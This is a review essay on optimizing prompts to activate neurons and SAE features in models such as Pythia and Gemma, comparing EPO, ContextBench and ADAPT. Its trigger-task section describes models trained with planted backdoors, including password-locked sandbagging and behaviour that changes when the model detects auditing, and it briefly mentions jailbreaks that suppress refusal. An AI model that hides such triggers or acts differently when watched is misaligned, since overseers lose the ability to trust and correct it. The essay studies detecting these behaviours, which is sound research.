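Thompson and colleagues studied neuron 5 in layer 10, which they call L10.N5, most closely. It responds to phrases that introduce an example. These six of the prompts that EPO found for it run from the most fluent to the least (the first is shortened):

| Prompt | Cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| … a specific frequency, so for example | 3.48 | 7.34 |
| priced in relation to the previous price (ie example, if | 3.81 | 6.71 |
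| Jenni Maree, use the percent (so if | 4.95 | 6.52 |
| Select Correspond with Source (For exampl, | 6.85 | 8.06 |
| Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example | 7.68 | 10.13 |
| Created // any percentage omissions, example f.ie. | 8.02 | 7.43 |

Compare the "Jenni Maree" prompt with the "Created" prompt. The second has the higher activation by 0.91 and the higher cross-entropy by 3.07. They score equally when the penalty exactly cancels the gain in activation:

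$$\lambda = \frac{7.43 - 6.52}{8.02 - 4.95} \approx 0.30.$$

The "Created" prompt scores higher than the "Jenni Maree" prompt when λ is below this value, and lower when λ is above it. At λ = 0.1, "Created" scores 6.63 and "Jenni Maree" scores 6.03. At λ = 1, they score −0.59 and 1.57. EPO uses eight penalty strengths, and the stranger "Created" prompt would score higher only at the two lowest. The more fluent "Jenni Maree" prompt would score higher at the other six.

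Neither prompt would survive selection against the others in the table, though. The "frequency" prompt has both a lower cross-entropy and a higher activation than "Jenni Maree", and "Longlowball" has the same two advantages over "Created". The preference between "frequency" and "Longlowball" switches at λ = 2.79/4.20, or about 0.66.

The misspelled prompt "For exampl," shows a limit of the weighted objective. No other prompt in the table beats it on both measures, so it lies on the frontier of these six, yet no value of λ gives it the highest score. At 0.66 it scores about 3.5 while the top two prompts score about 5.0, and at any other value at least one of those two still scores higher. A weighted sum selects only prompts on the outer edge of the frontier and misses those where the frontier bends inward. Thompson and colleagues found this one because they pooled many runs, in which it didn't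 have to outscore the other two.

### What 60 runs found

In 60 EPO runs on L10.N5, each from a random starting point, the highest activation in a run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. With cross-entropy limited to 5, it ranged from 0 to 8.6. A single run that finds no fluent trigger is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

Together, the runs showed that the neuron responds to "for example", "i.e.", "eg" and the Spanish "ejemplo". It also responds strongly to misspellings such as "Exsample" and "exmaple". These look like real triggers that are so rare in the data that a researcher would need a very large corpus to find them. Optimized text is most useful for finding triggers of this kind.

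Other prompts stack several phrases, such as "ie for example" or "example f.ie." Thompson and colleagues suggest that the neuron responds to several phrases separately, so each one in a stacked prompt adds to the activation. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the prompts and did not trace the computation. To test it, a researcher could find the earlier components that respond to "example" and to "i.e." in natural text, then ablate each in turn while running the model on the stacked prompt. If they are right, each ablation should remove part of the neuron's activation.

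Thompson and colleagues list the stacked phrases as adversarial, yet the prompt that ends in "(ie example, if" has a cross-entropy of 3.81, almost the same as the average for the Pile. An average over 12 tokens can stay low despite one odd combination if the rest of the text is predictable. The penalty also doesn't prevent other shortcuts. When they searched for prompts that make the model predict a chosen word, such as "dog", the resulting prompts often just repeated the word, so they had to ban it from the prompt.

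At a cross-entropy of about 4, the optimized prompts also produced activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the best equally fluent passages from 500 million tokens of the Pile. This gain is harder to dismiss than one produced by gibberish, though some of it may come from combinations that people don't write, such as the stacked phrases.

High activations still described only part of the neuron's behavior. L10.N5 responded almost exclusively to phrases about examples at activations above 5, but many unrelated prompts activated it below that level. Researchers call a unit with several unrelated triggers polysemantic, and a search that maximizes activation misses the weaker triggers. A neuron in layer 3 was hard to decipher even at its highest activations, responding strongly to words for components, to list items such as "1:" and to "depending". The penalty can make each prompt more readable,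 but the prompts may still have no common theme.

### The random-direction test

Thompson and colleagues also ran EPO on directions that nobody had reason to consider features. They drew 50 random vectors at each of seven layers of Pythia-12B's 5,120-dimensional residual stream and looked for text whose normalized activation vector pointed as far as possible along each one. They compared EPO with trying 1,024 prompts of random tokens and with scanning 100 million tokens of the Pile.

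Some directions are easier to reach than others, so each result was expressed as a number of standard deviations above the average for the random prompts. Without a limit on fluency, EPO reached the highest alignments. When optimized prompts were limited to a cross-entropy below 6, the corpus scan did slightly better, although the two distributions were broadly similar. EPO's advantage over the corpus on these directions therefore came from prompts above that limit.

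Making prompts more fluent reduced their alignment moderately. Among prompts within three standard deviations of the best alignment, the most fluent had cross-entropies distributed much like those of the Pile. So for a direction with no known meaning, EPO could find text about as predictable as ordinary writing that aligned with the direction far better than random tokens did.

Fluent text that strongly activates a direction is not evidence that the direction is a feature. A random direction doesn't correspond to a feature, but it overlaps slightly with many directions that the model uses. Among 100 million tokens, the contributions from these overlaps will add up to an unusually high activation on some ordinary passage, and an optimizer can construct such a passage too.

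Reading the texts would not necessarily expose the problem either. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed annotators sets of ten sentences from ordinary corpora. Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the sets that most activated a random direction in BERT, an older language model, compared with 80% of the sets for real neurons and 14% of the sets of sentences drawn at random. Similar sentences have similar activation vectors in BERT, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble one another.

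Automated ratings have a related weakness, in that SAEs can evidently score highly without learned decoder directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting values. The average interpretability score was 0.90 for the ordinary SAEs and 0.88 for the restricted ones, though the restricted SAEs' encoders could still learn.

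The random-direction test is also limited because an alignment many standard deviations above that of random prompts may still be small in absolute terms. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), a language model trained to write activating text reached an average cosine similarity of 0.76 with activations taken from real passages, but only 0.05 with random directions. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.) That result concerns a different model and method, but it suggests that text can shift activations along a random direction without making them point mainly that way.

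Thompson and colleagues also reported only alignment and fluency for these directions. They did not examine whether separate runs on the same random direction converged on one family of phrases, as the runs on L10.N5 did. Such a comparison would show whether agreement between runs is better evidence of a feature than activation is.

### From neurons to SAE features

Thompson and colleagues recommended applying EPO to SAE features because these tend to have fewer unrelated meanings than neurons, but they did not try it themselves. Shabalin and colleagues did so later in 2024 with GPT-2 Small and Gemma 1 2B, and Cardoso and colleagues describe the resulting prompts as moderately interpretable. For a GPT-2 feature that seemed to track legalization, the first attempt produced a mostly readable prompt that activated the feature more than any passage in a sample of 3 million tokens. Shabalin and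 colleagues had interpreted a Gemma feature as meaning that something is prohibited, but the prompts EPO produced for it were mostly about meetings, so they concluded that their interpretation was wrong.

A fluency penalty can also put words unrelated to the feature into the text. In Shabalin and colleagues' work, Gemma gave high probability to a few odd fragments, such as "increa" and "secon", at the very start of a text. Prompts that began with these fragments got a better fluency score, so the fragments came to dominate the openings. They solved this by placing the standard opening of a chat before every prompt.

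In the Gemma experiments, the score was the dot product of the residual stream with the feature's decoder direction. An SAE computes a feature's activation with the encoder direction instead, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the feature was strongly active.

When De Schamphelaere and colleagues later used EPO to match activations from real passages in Qwen3.6-27B, its prompts reached an average cosine similarity of 0.40, which was 0.17 lower than that of the best passages from a corpus of 10 million tokens. The penalty did lower cross-entropy as intended. EPO's prompts averaged 4.9, compared with 13.2 for GCG's, which reached about the same similarity.

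### The routes that EPO leaves unexamined

EPO's objective contains the activation and the cross-entropy, and neither depends on how the activation arises. Thompson and colleagues hoped for a version that would encourage "mechanistic diversity", meaning a range of prompts that activate the same feature through different upstream circuits. To tell the circuits apart, they suggested measuring how neurons and attention heads feed into one another. Different random starts already give some variety, but two prompts with different words may use the same circuit. A mechanistically diverse set would show that a feature has several upstream circuits, but a researcher would still have to compare these with the circuits that natural text uses, since some might occur only in optimized text.

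The closest they came to a causal check was to try 32 replacement tokens at each position in an optimized prompt and record how far the activation fell. A neuron in layer 2 depended only on tokens near the end of the prompt, while neurons in layers 12 and 17 also depended on earlier words. Researchers developed most causal checks for direct edits to activations, whereas this test changes the optimized text itself. It identifies which words are responsible for the activation, but not how the model computes the activation from them.

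They ran no downstream test, so their results don't show whether L10.N5 affects Pythia's next-word predictions the same way after "example f.ie." as after an ordinary "for example". Ablating the neuron in both cases and comparing how the predictions change would test this.

Later work measured how optimized prompts change a model's answers. In *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent*, Saini, Tang and Liu (2026) used EPO to find prompts that move the activation away from directions associated with unwanted traits. One trait was sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's stated opinion. Llama 3.1 8B preferred the sycophantic answer on 72% of the questions without a prompt and on 50% with an optimized one, so it no longer favored either answer. Prompts optimized for a random direction changed the rate by less than two percentage points in each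 of the three models tested. For this trait, the effect on answers distinguished a meaningful direction from a random one, which activation and fluency had not done.

But the change in answers doesn't show how the prompts caused it either. In many of the questions, the sycophantic answer was labeled "(A)", and some of the optimized prompts contained the letter of the other option. Saini and colleagues attribute the success of these prompts to the model's tendency to repeat what is in its context, which would shift the answers without changing how the user's opinion affects the model.

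## ContextBench: keeping only optimized text in the range of human writing

EPO gives the researcher a range of prompts for each feature but no rule for choosing among them. ContextBench, a benchmark by Graham and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), supplies one. After a search finishes, they discard every text whose cross-entropy falls outside the range of human writing and judge the search by the best text left. The same rule applies to every method, so they can compare a gradient search with sentences written by a chatbot or a person.

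### The tasks

ContextBench has 715 tasks, and in 205 of them the goal is to produce text that activates a given SAE feature as strongly as possible. The features come from two open models, Google's Gemma 2 2B and a Llama model from Meta. Graham and colleagues graded each feature as low, medium or high on three properties they expected to affect the difficulty of the search. Density is the share of tokens on which the feature fires. Vocabulary diversity is low if the feature fires on a single word and high if it fires on many related ones. Locality describes whether the feature fires sharply on single tokens, like a detector for question marks, or across a whole passage, like a detector for French. Each of the 27 combinations of grades has at least two features.

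Another 500 tasks come from 100 short stories with five target words each. The search may rewrite only one sentence of each story. In one story, Max tries a new hiking trail, and the last sentence breaks off at "When Max reached the summit, he was". The original text leads naturally to "triumphant", and the search has to make "injured" more likely instead. The score is the difference between the two words' logits, the raw values that the model converts into probabilities. EPO replaced a sentence about checking the forecast and packing extra water with "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear."

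The last ten tasks use models trained to behave abnormally when a particular trigger appears in the text. The search starts from the abnormal behavior and has to recover the trigger.

The story and trigger tasks measure the model's output, which EPO's original experiments on neurons did not. These tasks change only the text, whereas ablation and patching edit activations directly. A success therefore shows that the text changed the output, but not how the change happened inside the model.

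### A band with two limits

EPO still applies its fluency penalty during these searches. The filter then keeps only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, which corresponds to a perplexity between about 20 and 8,100. From these, it selects the text with the highest score, regardless of fluency.

The six prompts for L10.N5 in the previous section show that the upper limit can change which prompt is selected. All six would pass ContextBench's filter, which would then select the garbled "Longlowball" prompt because it has the highest activation. Under the limit of 6 that Thompson and colleagues used, the filter would select the far more readable "frequency" prompt.

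Short texts tend to have high perplexity, which is some reason to set a generous upper limit. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, used GPT-2 Large to compute the perplexity of text from well-written Wikipedia articles. Most texts shorter than 25 tokens had a perplexity between 100 and 1,000, or a cross-entropy between 4.6 and 6.9. Graham and colleagues chose their limits to match human writing, and all the human-written story sentences in their comparison fell within them. This shows that the range is wide enough for human sentences, but not whether it excludes much other text.

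The lower limit excludes text that is too predictable, which a penalty can't do because it always gives more predictable text a better score. Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, asked crowdworkers to rate continuations written by GPT-2. Ratings rose with the text's probability up to a log probability of about −58, which is a cross-entropy of 1.9 at the 30-token length they used. Ratings fell above that point because the most probable continuations tended to repeat themselves.

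Wang and colleagues produced the same problem deliberately by repeating the last ten tokens of each Wikipedia text. One repetition lowered the average perplexity from 412 to 36, and three lowered it to 14. A minimum perplexity of 20 would therefore tend to exclude the text with three repetitions but admit the text with one.

The lower limit also excludes good writing. If the cross-entropies of Thompson and colleagues' slices of the Pile follow a bell curve, about a quarter of the slices fall below 3. Those values come from a different model, so they don't transfer exactly, but the band clearly excludes some of the more predictable ordinary text and allows text far less predictable than ordinary writing.

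### Whether people agree with cross-entropy

Graham and colleagues checked their fluency measure, cross-entropy, against human judgment. Five annotators rated the fluency of 80 sentences from the story task on a scale from 0 to 5. The sentences came in equal numbers from EPO, two new variants of it, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model from 2024. The annotators agreed closely with one another, and the Spearman correlation between their average ratings and negative cross-entropy was 0.94.

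This high correlation strongly supports using cross-entropy to rank sentences like these. But the sample ranged from a chatbot's prose to near-gibberish, and ranking is easier across such a wide range than among sentences of similar quality. The sample also can't have included many repetitive sentences that scored well but read badly, or the correlation would have been lower, so the result doesn't test the lower limit. And the annotators judged only whether a sentence reads naturally, not whether it helps anyone understand a feature.

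### Rewriting several tokens at once

EPO easily gets stuck when it replaces one token at a time, so both new variants occasionally interrupt the search to make larger changes.

In EPO-Assist, GPT-4o receives the current texts ranked by score every 50 steps and writes new ones. For SAE features, it is instructed to write some grammatical paraphrases of the best texts and some texts that try out different hypotheses about what activates the feature. The new texts are added to the population, and the gradient search continues from there. GPT-4o can turn a string of effective but disjointed words into a sentence, and the search then tests whether the sentence still activates the feature.

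EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a diffusion language model trained to restore randomly hidden tokens in a text, so it can fill a gap using the words on both sides. Every 15 steps, the search freezes the tokens that contribute most to the activation, along with a few random tokens that help keep the text grammatical. LLaDA then refills the other positions. The method works only if the score can be divided among the tokens, as a feature's activation can.

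Like a fluency penalty, either method may introduce words unrelated to the feature. EPO-Inpainting at least records which tokens it froze because they contributed to the feature's activation.

### Results within the band

The detailed results cover 102 of the features, all from Gemma 2 2B. The search maximized each feature's highest activation at any token. The activations below are normalized so that the corpus passages have a median of 1.

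| Source of the text | Features with a text in the band | Median activation | Features on which it beat the corpus passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO-Inpainting | 101 | 2.72 | 96% |
| EPO-Assist | 101 | 2.81 | 94% |
| EPO | 101 | 2.40 | 95% |
| GCG (no fluency penalty) | 80 | 1.44 | 55% |
| Maximally activating examples | 99 | 1.00 | – |
| GPT-4o | 75 | 0.77 | 13% |

All three versions of EPO produced much stronger activations than the corpus passages, but they differed less from one another. EPO-Inpainting beat plain EPO on 60% of the features, and EPO-Assist beat it on 57%. If EPO-Inpainting and EPO were equally good, a gap as large as the one between them would appear by chance about 6% of the time, so the evidence that rewriting helps is much weaker than the evidence that gradients help.

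EPO-Assist beat GPT-4o on 99% of the features, or 101 of 102. GPT-4o had a text inside the band for only 75, so the calculation must count a missing text as a loss. The missing texts were probably too predictable, in which case the lower limit caused at least 26 of GPT-4o's losses. The win rates therefore partly measure how often a method produces text inside the band, but this hardly changes the conclusion, because GPT-4o also lost on all but one of the other features.

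The choice of helper had a similar effect in the story task. With the smaller GPT-4o mini as the helper, the texts had an average cross-entropy of 5.4, compared with 8.5 with GPT-4o, but they improved the logit difference by 1.7 instead of 2.2. When only texts inside the band counted, the GPT-4o mini version won 60% of the time, because more of its texts qualified. A stricter or looser band could reverse such a ranking.

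Activations rose most clearly with vocabulary diversity. This would fit the stacked phrases that EPO found for L10.N5, because the search can combine more triggers when a feature has many of them.

The methods ranked differently on stories, where GPT-4o beat EPO on 73% of the 66 compared and EPO-Assist on 68%. GPT-4o was given the target word, an advantage the helper in EPO-Assist lacked. A chatbot can also easily guess what might injure a hiker. Access to the model's internals is most useful when common sense doesn't suggest the trigger, as with an SAE feature.

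### Correcting a label and a set of examples

In two cases, the optimized text contradicted the available documentation of a feature. The maximally activating examples for one feature suggested that it fires mainly on recent celebrities, but the EPO methods reached higher activations with text about famous people of the past, so the feature probably tracks fame more broadly.

The other feature had a misleading description on Neuronpedia, a public website that lists SAE features with short descriptions and top passages. The feature fires mostly on the number "1". GPT-4o worked from the description and the passages and wrote texts that missed this, while the EPO methods found inputs that activated the feature strongly. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a feature's 45 Neuronpedia examples mostly showed the English word "the", although the feature also responds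 to words for "in the" in Italian and other languages.

These are the most useful results in the benchmark because anyone can check them on natural text. If ordinary sentences about Napoleon or Cleopatra activate the celebrity feature, the trigger is real, regardless of how the search found it. But Graham and colleagues picked the two features as interesting cases, so the results can't be used to estimate how often optimized text corrects a label. They also cover only what activates each feature, not how the feature affects the output.

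### Shortcuts in the stories

Some optimized texts reach the target in a way unrelated to what the researcher wanted to learn. In one story, economists find a young politician's healthcare plan "sound", and the target word is "rash". EPO produced "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache", which makes "rash" more likely in its medical sense. That sentence is barely English, but a fluent one about a patient with shingles and a fever could also make "rash" more likely, and no limit on cross-entropy would exclude it.

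Other shortcuts are already fluent. After "He installed new locks and an advanced alarm system", the model predicted that the house would be "secure". EPO added "however" at the end, which made "vulnerable" the probable continuation. Sometimes the search put the target word itself into the sentence, which Thompson and colleagues had prevented by banning that word.

None of these shortcuts requires unusual computation inside the model. People mention a rash after listing symptoms and use "however" to reverse a point, so the model may well process these sentences as it processes natural text. A causal check comparing them with natural text might show no difference. The problem is that the score specifies a word, while the researcher had a meaning in mind.

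An SAE feature can be a more precise target than a word. A feature for reckless decisions, for example, need not fire on "rash" when it means a skin complaint. But the researcher then relies on the feature's label, which may be wrong, as with the feature that fires on "1".

### Searching for a planted trigger

The trigger tasks have a known right answer, so they show how often a search reaches the target output for the wrong reason. In the simplest models, the trigger is a password that makes the model answer science questions incorrectly. EPO recovered a one-token password in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%. Neither recovered a password of two or three tokens. Graham and colleagues attribute this to the token-by-token search, which gets no reward until the password is complete.

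The search often produced wrong answers anyway. Some texts placed a new question before the real one, and others gave the model a different task. Others had no visible connection to the password or the question. These texts still scored well on the measure that the search was maximizing.

When the trigger was a broad class of text instead of a password, the results were mixed. For a model that reacts to recent news, EPO found some fragments on suitable subjects, including one that did not occur in the model's training examples. But GPT-4o rated the optimized texts' resemblance to recent headlines at only about 1 out of 10 on average. For another model, which reacts to signs that someone is auditing it, GPT-4o was given an optimized text mixed with three real triggers and asked to pick the odd one out. It picked the optimized text every time.

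Graham and colleagues suspected that the output was too indirect a target, and tested this on the audit model. They trained a linear probe to find a direction that separates the model's activations on text with the trigger from those on text without it, then ran EPO with the probe's output as the score. The new texts were much closer to the trigger and contained some of its typical vocabulary, but were still far from fluent.

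The improvement depended on labeled examples of the trigger, which an investigator looking for an unknown trigger wouldn't have. The new target was also both inside the model and built with knowledge of the trigger, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these two changes. It shows that EPO can approach a trigger when given a direction that tracks it, but not that internal targets are better in general. A fairer test would use an SAE feature, because SAEs are trained without labels for the trigger.

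### Informative shortcuts and artifacts

Graham and colleagues separate informative shortcuts from uninformative artifacts. If an SAE feature fires on a spelling pattern and not on the concept in its label, a text that exploits the spelling reveals something true about the feature. They also point out that switching the model to another task resembles the way people attack real systems. The cross-entropy filter removes some of the artifacts, and the researchers sort the rest by reading the texts. They warn users of the benchmark that a person has to review the results, because the metrics can't fully detect these shortcuts.

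The distinction is sensible, but it depends partly on what a researcher wants to learn. The shingles sentence is useless for finding out what makes a model doubt a healthcare plan, but it is a reasonable example for studying how the model handles words with two meanings.

Reviewers also can't reliably apply the distinction by reading the texts. They tend to call a text informative if they can think of a reason why it works, and people find such reasons easily, as Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators did for random directions. A text that mentions a refund but gets most of its activation from interference would look like an ordinary trigger, while one with a real but unfamiliar trigger might look like an artifact.

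A researcher could test the reviewer's explanation by writing new, ordinary sentences that share only the supposed cause with the optimized text. If that cause is "however", the researcher would put the word at the end of many unrelated sentences. The explanation is wrong if the effect disappears. The researcher would still have to run an ablation on the optimized text itself to learn about the model's computation.

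## ADAPT: does a fluency penalty make the text more informative?

EPO and ContextBench both rest on the assumption that researchers can learn more about a feature from fluent text than from gibberish. Cardoso and colleagues tested that assumption in February 2026. They ran the same search with and without a fluency penalty and asked three people to rate how clearly the resulting text showed what each feature tracks. The penalty hardly changed the ratings at the strength they chose. Text from their own search method, ADAPT, got significantly higher ratings, but ADAPT differs from the plain search in several ways.

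### How ADAPT searches

An attacker can reuse a successful jailbreak prompt many times, so finding one may be worth hours of computing. A researcher studying features has to repeat the search for each feature and needs a faster method. Runs in Cardoso and colleagues' experiments took about 80 seconds on one GPU.

ADAPT begins with a beam search, which needs no gradients. The search starts from single tokens, extends them with likely next tokens under the language model, keeps the sequences with the highest activation, and repeats. Appending alone would work badly, because ADAPT measures the activation at the last token, and each appended token becomes the new last token. For a feature that fires on only one word, the search would just repeat that word. ADAPT therefore also inserts tokens in the middle of a sequence, which can improve the words leading up to the one that activates the feature.

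The main stage then edits ten-token prompts for 25 rounds. In about half the rounds, ADAPT replaces tokens from a gradient-based shortlist, as GCG does. In the others, it samples replacements from the model's own predictions. Sampling finds useful replacements that the shortlist would miss. Cardoso and colleagues found many sampled replacements that raised the activation even though the gradient had ranked them near the bottom, and these were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens.

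ADAPT also keeps its prompts in three separate groups, each with its own starting point and two slots reserved for its best prompts. This prevents variants of one prompt from filling all the slots, as happens in EPO, and gives the researcher several independent examples for each feature.

Finally, ADAPT has a fluency penalty that takes effect late in the run. In round *t*, a prompt with activation *a* and cross-entropy *H* scores

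$$a - \lambda_t \max(0,\, H - \tau), \qquad \lambda_t = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{1 + e^{-s(t - t_{\text{mid}})}}.$$

Prompts with a cross-entropy below the threshold τ incur no penalty. The penalty's weight $\lambda_t$ rises along an S-shaped curve toward its maximum, which was 3 in the experiments. The curve is steepest at round $t_{\text{mid}}$, and *s* controls its steepness. With *s* = 0.5 and $t_{\text{mid}}$ = 15 (invented values), the weight would be 0.02 in round 5, 1.5 in round 15 and 2.98 in round 25. The search can therefore find a strong trigger first and make the text more fluent afterwards.

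### Measuring activation against a corpus

The same activation may be very high for one feature and ordinary for another, so Cardoso and colleagues compare each optimized prompt with the feature's maximally activating examples. The activation ratio is the prompt's activation divided by that of the top corpus passage. The activation rank is the place the prompt would take among the top 15 passages, from 1 (above all of them) to 16 (below all of them). If the top passage reaches 40 and three others exceed 30, a prompt that reaches 30 has a ratio of 0.75 and a rank of 5.

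Both measures depend on how much text the corpus contains. Cardoso and colleagues took their corpus data from Neuronpedia, which lists 36,864 passages of 128 tokens (about 4.7 million tokens) for one SAE on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the model they studied. Thompson and colleagues compared EPO's prompts with a sample about a hundred times as large. For a rare feature, a ratio above 1 may therefore mean only that Neuronpedia's smaller sample contains no good example.

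The main comparison covered 486 SAE features from six layers. Cardoso and colleagues chose features that varied in density, vocabulary diversity and locality, the properties that Graham and colleagues used for ContextBench. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70.4% of the features, than EPO on 78.6%, and than BEAST, a beam search that only appends likely tokens, on 84.0%. GCG did better than BEAST in the early layers and slightly worse in the last ones. This may explain why ADAPT, which combines the two approaches, performed more evenly across layers.

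GCG also beat EPO on 63.2% of the features, although EPO had done much better on ContextBench. ContextBench counted only text inside its band, whereas Cardoso and colleagues counted raw activation, however strange the text was. They also ran GCG on six independent prompts for each feature, while EPO's slots tend to converge on one idea. This result is therefore weak evidence about EPO's penalty, and testing the penalty required a narrower experiment.

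### Adding a penalty to a plain search

A fluency penalty might lead to higher final activations by keeping the search from getting stuck on gibberish prompts where no single replacement raises the activation. It might also make the text easier to interpret, even if it lowers the activation.

Cardoso and colleagues tested the first possibility by adding a cross-entropy penalty to GCG. They used 50 features from the last three of their six layers, favoring those on which plain GCG did badly. They defined a feature's difficulty as the inverse of GCG's average activation ratio over a whole run. A feature on which GCG averages a quarter of the top corpus activation has a difficulty of 4.

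The penalty weights tested were 0.3, 1, 3 and 9, and higher weights lowered the activation across the whole set. A constant penalty therefore doesn't seem to help GCG when its search gets stuck. *Prompts have evil twins* (2023) reports a similar tradeoff in a search for prompts that imitate a known prompt. With a fluency penalty, the prompts contained fewer strange tokens but matched the original less well. In FluentPrompt, however, the fluency term improved accuracy on the classification tasks.

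Cardoso and colleagues point out that the result also doesn't apply to ADAPT, because ADAPT uses little or no penalty while it is still searching for a trigger.

### What the raters found

For the second possibility, three raters scored prompts for 60 features. These were the 50 difficult features and ten more with an activation ratio above 1. For each feature, the raters saw a prompt from plain GCG, one from GCG with a penalty weight of 1, and one from ADAPT, in random order. They also saw an explanation of the feature and its maximally activating examples. They used this scale:

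| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The prompt shows no pattern |
| 2 | The general subject is right, but the rest is unclear |
| 3 | The pattern makes sense given the explanation and examples, but not from the prompt alone |
| 4 | The pattern is clear but differs from the corpus examples, for instance in language |
| 5 | The pattern is obvious and matches the corpus examples |

Plain GCG's ratings rose with activation (correlation 0.645). Even without a fluency penalty, the great majority of prompts that activated the feature more strongly than the top corpus passage were interpretable. Adding the penalty made no significant difference. It slightly narrowed the spread of the scores but didn't raise them.

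Disfluent text can still show what a feature tracks. In a separate experiment, Cardoso and colleagues used ADAPT to activate two features at once, one for the Marvel films and one for magnets. The result was "times aanki Stark magnet first unveiled as the", in which "Stark magnet" combines Iron Man's surname with the other feature's subject.

However, the correlation compares prompts for different features. Failed searches produce low activation and text with no pattern, while successful ones produce higher activation and text with a clearer pattern. This could create a strong correlation even if activation didn't help identify the clearest of several prompts for the same feature. A prompt with higher activation can be less clear, as EPO's "Longlowball" and "frequency" prompts for L10.N5 show.

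A useful penalty might also have made no difference in this test for several reasons. One is that a weight of 1 may have been too weak. The search subtracts the penalty from the raw activation, which is typically much higher for features in later layers. For a feature whose top corpus activation is 80, lowering a prompt's cross-entropy from 12 to 6 would improve its score by only 6 points at a weight of 1, but by 54 points at a weight of 9. Cardoso and colleagues did not report the cross-entropy of the penalized prompts, so it is unclear how much more fluent the penalty made them. The raters never saw prompts from the runs with weights of 3 or 9.

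The choice of features also matters, because most of the 60 were features on which GCG often fails to find a strong trigger, and a penalty can't clarify a trigger that the search has not found. The penalty should help most when the search reaches a high activation with text that nobody can interpret. The ten added features were too few to conclude much about that case.

The ratings were also noisy. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.650, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. *K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) gives 0.80 as a satisfactory value and 0.67 as the minimum for tentative conclusions. The agreement was only slightly below that minimum, and averaging three ratings removes some of the noise, but the remaining noise could still have hidden a modest benefit. GCG's results also varied, with repeated runs from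 the same starting prompt typically ending at activations that differed by about 20% of the top corpus activation.

### Why ADAPT's higher ratings don't isolate the penalty

ADAPT scored significantly higher than GCG, and Cardoso and colleagues consider this the strongest support for its design. The evidence is somewhat weaker than their p-value of less than 10⁻⁸ suggests. The test statistic they report is too large for a paired test on 60 features, so they probably counted the three raters' scores for each prompt as separate results, even though those scores are not independent.

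One rater was an author of the paper, and the authors also wrote the explanations. The random order limits bias, but someone familiar with the methods might recognize their typical output. A more basic problem is that the raters could see the explanations. Someone who knows that a feature tracks magnets will find "magnet" in a jumble of tokens, but other readers may not know which word matters. A score of 3 allows for this difference, but people who have read the explanation can't easily judge what the prompt alone would have told them.

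The comparison also can't show which part of ADAPT raised the ratings, because ADAPT differs from GCG in its starting prompts, edits, groups and penalty, and Cardoso and colleagues did not test it without the penalty. Both the beam search and half of the later edits choose tokens to which the model assigns high probability, which favors fluent text even without a penalty in the score. ADAPT's ratings could therefore even be evidence that fluency helps.

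Another of their experiments suggests that the starting text matters. They ran GCG from one prompt generated by a language model and one made of random tokens, and the generated prompt led to a higher activation in 62% of cases. With only one prompt of each kind, this is weak evidence for starting from fluent text in general, but it shows why the parts of ADAPT need separate tests. The most useful test would run ADAPT with and without its late penalty, keep everything else the same, and report the cross-entropy of both sets of prompts alongside the ratings.

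### Does naming the feature fix the mechanism?

Cardoso and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why a search for feature-activating text may not need a fluency penalty. Attackers often want fluent prompts because some systems block text with high perplexity, but interpretability experiments don't have this filter. Attacks also aim at a behavior, such as complying with a harmful request, which several mechanisms can produce. A prompt might suppress the model's tendency to refuse, redirect its attention, or do both. A search for feature-activating text directly targets a feature inside the model, so they argue that it is mechanistically specific "by construction".

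This is right about the endpoint. ContextBench's search could make "rash" likely by evoking the word's medical sense, but a search that maximizes one feature's activation can't succeed by activating only a different feature.

But the search target is a single number, and the feature's own signal, cross-talk, or an unusual residual can all raise it. Cardoso and colleagues acknowledge that SAE directions overlap and can interfere, especially at low activations. Knowing which feature was targeted is therefore not enough to identify what upstream raised its activation.

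ADAPT calls the feature the "intervention site", a term that suits direct edits better. Optimized text also changes what the earlier layers compute, so it is less precise than a direct edit.

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, show that a named feature constrains the input only loosely. They adapted GCG to change one token in a text so that it activates a feature that an unrelated text activates strongly. In their main experiment, on Gemma 2 9B, they could manipulate over 60% of the features they chose. Replacing "than" with "computer" in one movie review raised the target feature from 8,351st to 15th among the SAE's features. The same feature ranked seventh on a phrase from another review, "an arthritic attempt at directing", which has no obvious connection to computers.

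Li and colleagues then used linear probes to check whether the model still represented the original text's subject or tone after the edits. The probes' miss rate rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. Li and colleagues conclude that small edits can change the SAE's features without substantially changing the model's own representation.

This doesn't prove that the features fired by an unnatural route. In another of their examples, the word "estate" in a headline about Google's shares activated a feature that also fires on a headline about owners seeking a ballpark deal. A feature for property would explain both. A probe for business news could still give the right answer after the edit had added the concept of property, so the probes can't rule out that the edit added a real trigger for the feature. Li and colleagues counted a feature as switched on if its activation was above zero, while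 Cardoso and colleagues looked for the highest activation possible. Neither study traced how the earlier layers produced the activation.

The argument also does not show that the feature affects the output in its usual way. If researchers replace *x* with the SAE's reconstruction, a given activation of the feature adds the same multiple of its decoder row $d_i$ in any text. But in an ordinary run, the SAE only measures the activations, and the later layers receive *x* itself. Since the encoder column and decoder row are separate vectors, a strange text could activate the feature strongly without moving *x* much along $d_i$. The later layers also respond to whatever else the text has changed in *x*, which may include dormant directions.

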